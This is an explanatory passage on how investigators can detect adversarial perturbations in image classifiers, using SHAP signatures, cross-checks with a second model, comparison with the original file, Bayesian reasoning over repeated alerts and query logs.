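The SHAP signatures offer a more encouraging example. Fidel and colleagues show the signature of a car picture that an attack had pushed to the label "cat". It contains two of the five rows of important neurons typical of cars, along with part of a cluster typical of cats. This is only one picture, and they call their reading of it speculative. But the signature covers all ten classes, so it can hold traces of both the original class and the class the attack pushed the picture toward. After a successful class attack, the label already gives the new class, so the trace of the original class is the useful part. Before the label changes, a trace of cat in a picture still labelled "car" might reveal the attack's target. However, Fidel and colleagues excluded attacked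 pictures whose labels had not changed from their data.

A second model could also help identify an attack. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (Chang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate model, trained on images and text, to examine suspicious pictures. It measures how well a picture matches a written concept such as "an airplane with its wings and body in the sky", how strongly the model predicts that concept, and where in the picture the model locates it. A perturbation built against one classifier may affect an unrelated model less. If the classifier finds nearly as much evidence for fish as for monkey and the second model finds none for fish, the classifier's evidence for fish probably comes from a weakness of the classifier rather than the content of the picture. Attacks sometimes transfer between models, so agreement between the two would not rule out an attack.

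### Evidence from outside the picture

Finding the original image can be more useful than any of these methods. If an investigator finds it on the camera or in an earlier upload, the perturbation is the difference between the two files. The investigator can then compute the maps and logits of both versions for every class, and has the input needed for a tool like the one in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*. As a control, the investigator can save the original again with the same compression settings. If that produces the same shift, compression could explain it without an attack.

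Repeated attempts are informative because each alert raises the starting probability of an attack for the sender's next picture. With a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, each alert multiplies the odds that the sender is an attacker by 95. If one sender in 10,000 perturbs every picture they submit, the chance that a sender is an attacker is about 0.9% after one alert. That chance rises to 47% if the sender's first two pictures both trigger alerts, and to about 99% if the first three all do.

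This calculation assumes that false alarms on different pictures are independent, which is often wrong. Someone whose old phone compresses photographs heavily could trigger an alert with every one. The sender's earlier pictures, or pictures from the same phone model, would show whether alerts are normal for that source.

The direction of the shifts can also indicate the attack's purpose. If five flagged pictures show unrelated subjects, such as a truck, a dog and a church, and the logit for "fish" is unusually high in all of them, a deliberate attempt to push pictures toward that class becomes much more likely. If ten classes were equally likely to gain by chance, the other four pictures would match the first only once in 10,000 cases. In real networks, some wrong classes gain more often than others, so the chance of a coincidence should be estimated from how often "fish" gains on clean pictures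 after ordinary processing.

Records of submissions can help in the same way. An attacker without a copy of the network has to experiment on the live system. The query-based map attack by Vitrack Tamam and her co-authors submitted up to 50,000 slightly different versions of one picture. A service that keeps logs could notice such a series even if every picture looked normal and kept its label. An attacker who has a copy of the network can prepare the perturbation elsewhere and submit only the finished picture, so a clean log doesn't rule out an attack.

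The likely purpose of a shift also depends on who uses the classifier's output. A shifted map with an unchanged label matters to a doctor who picks a biopsy site from the map, but hardly matters to a photo service that shows users only the label. An attacker would have little reason to shift the map on the photo service, so an investigator might reconsider compression or noise as the cause. The perturbation alone can't establish purpose, because a company auditing its own classifier and an attacker trying to deceive it could produce exactly the same image.
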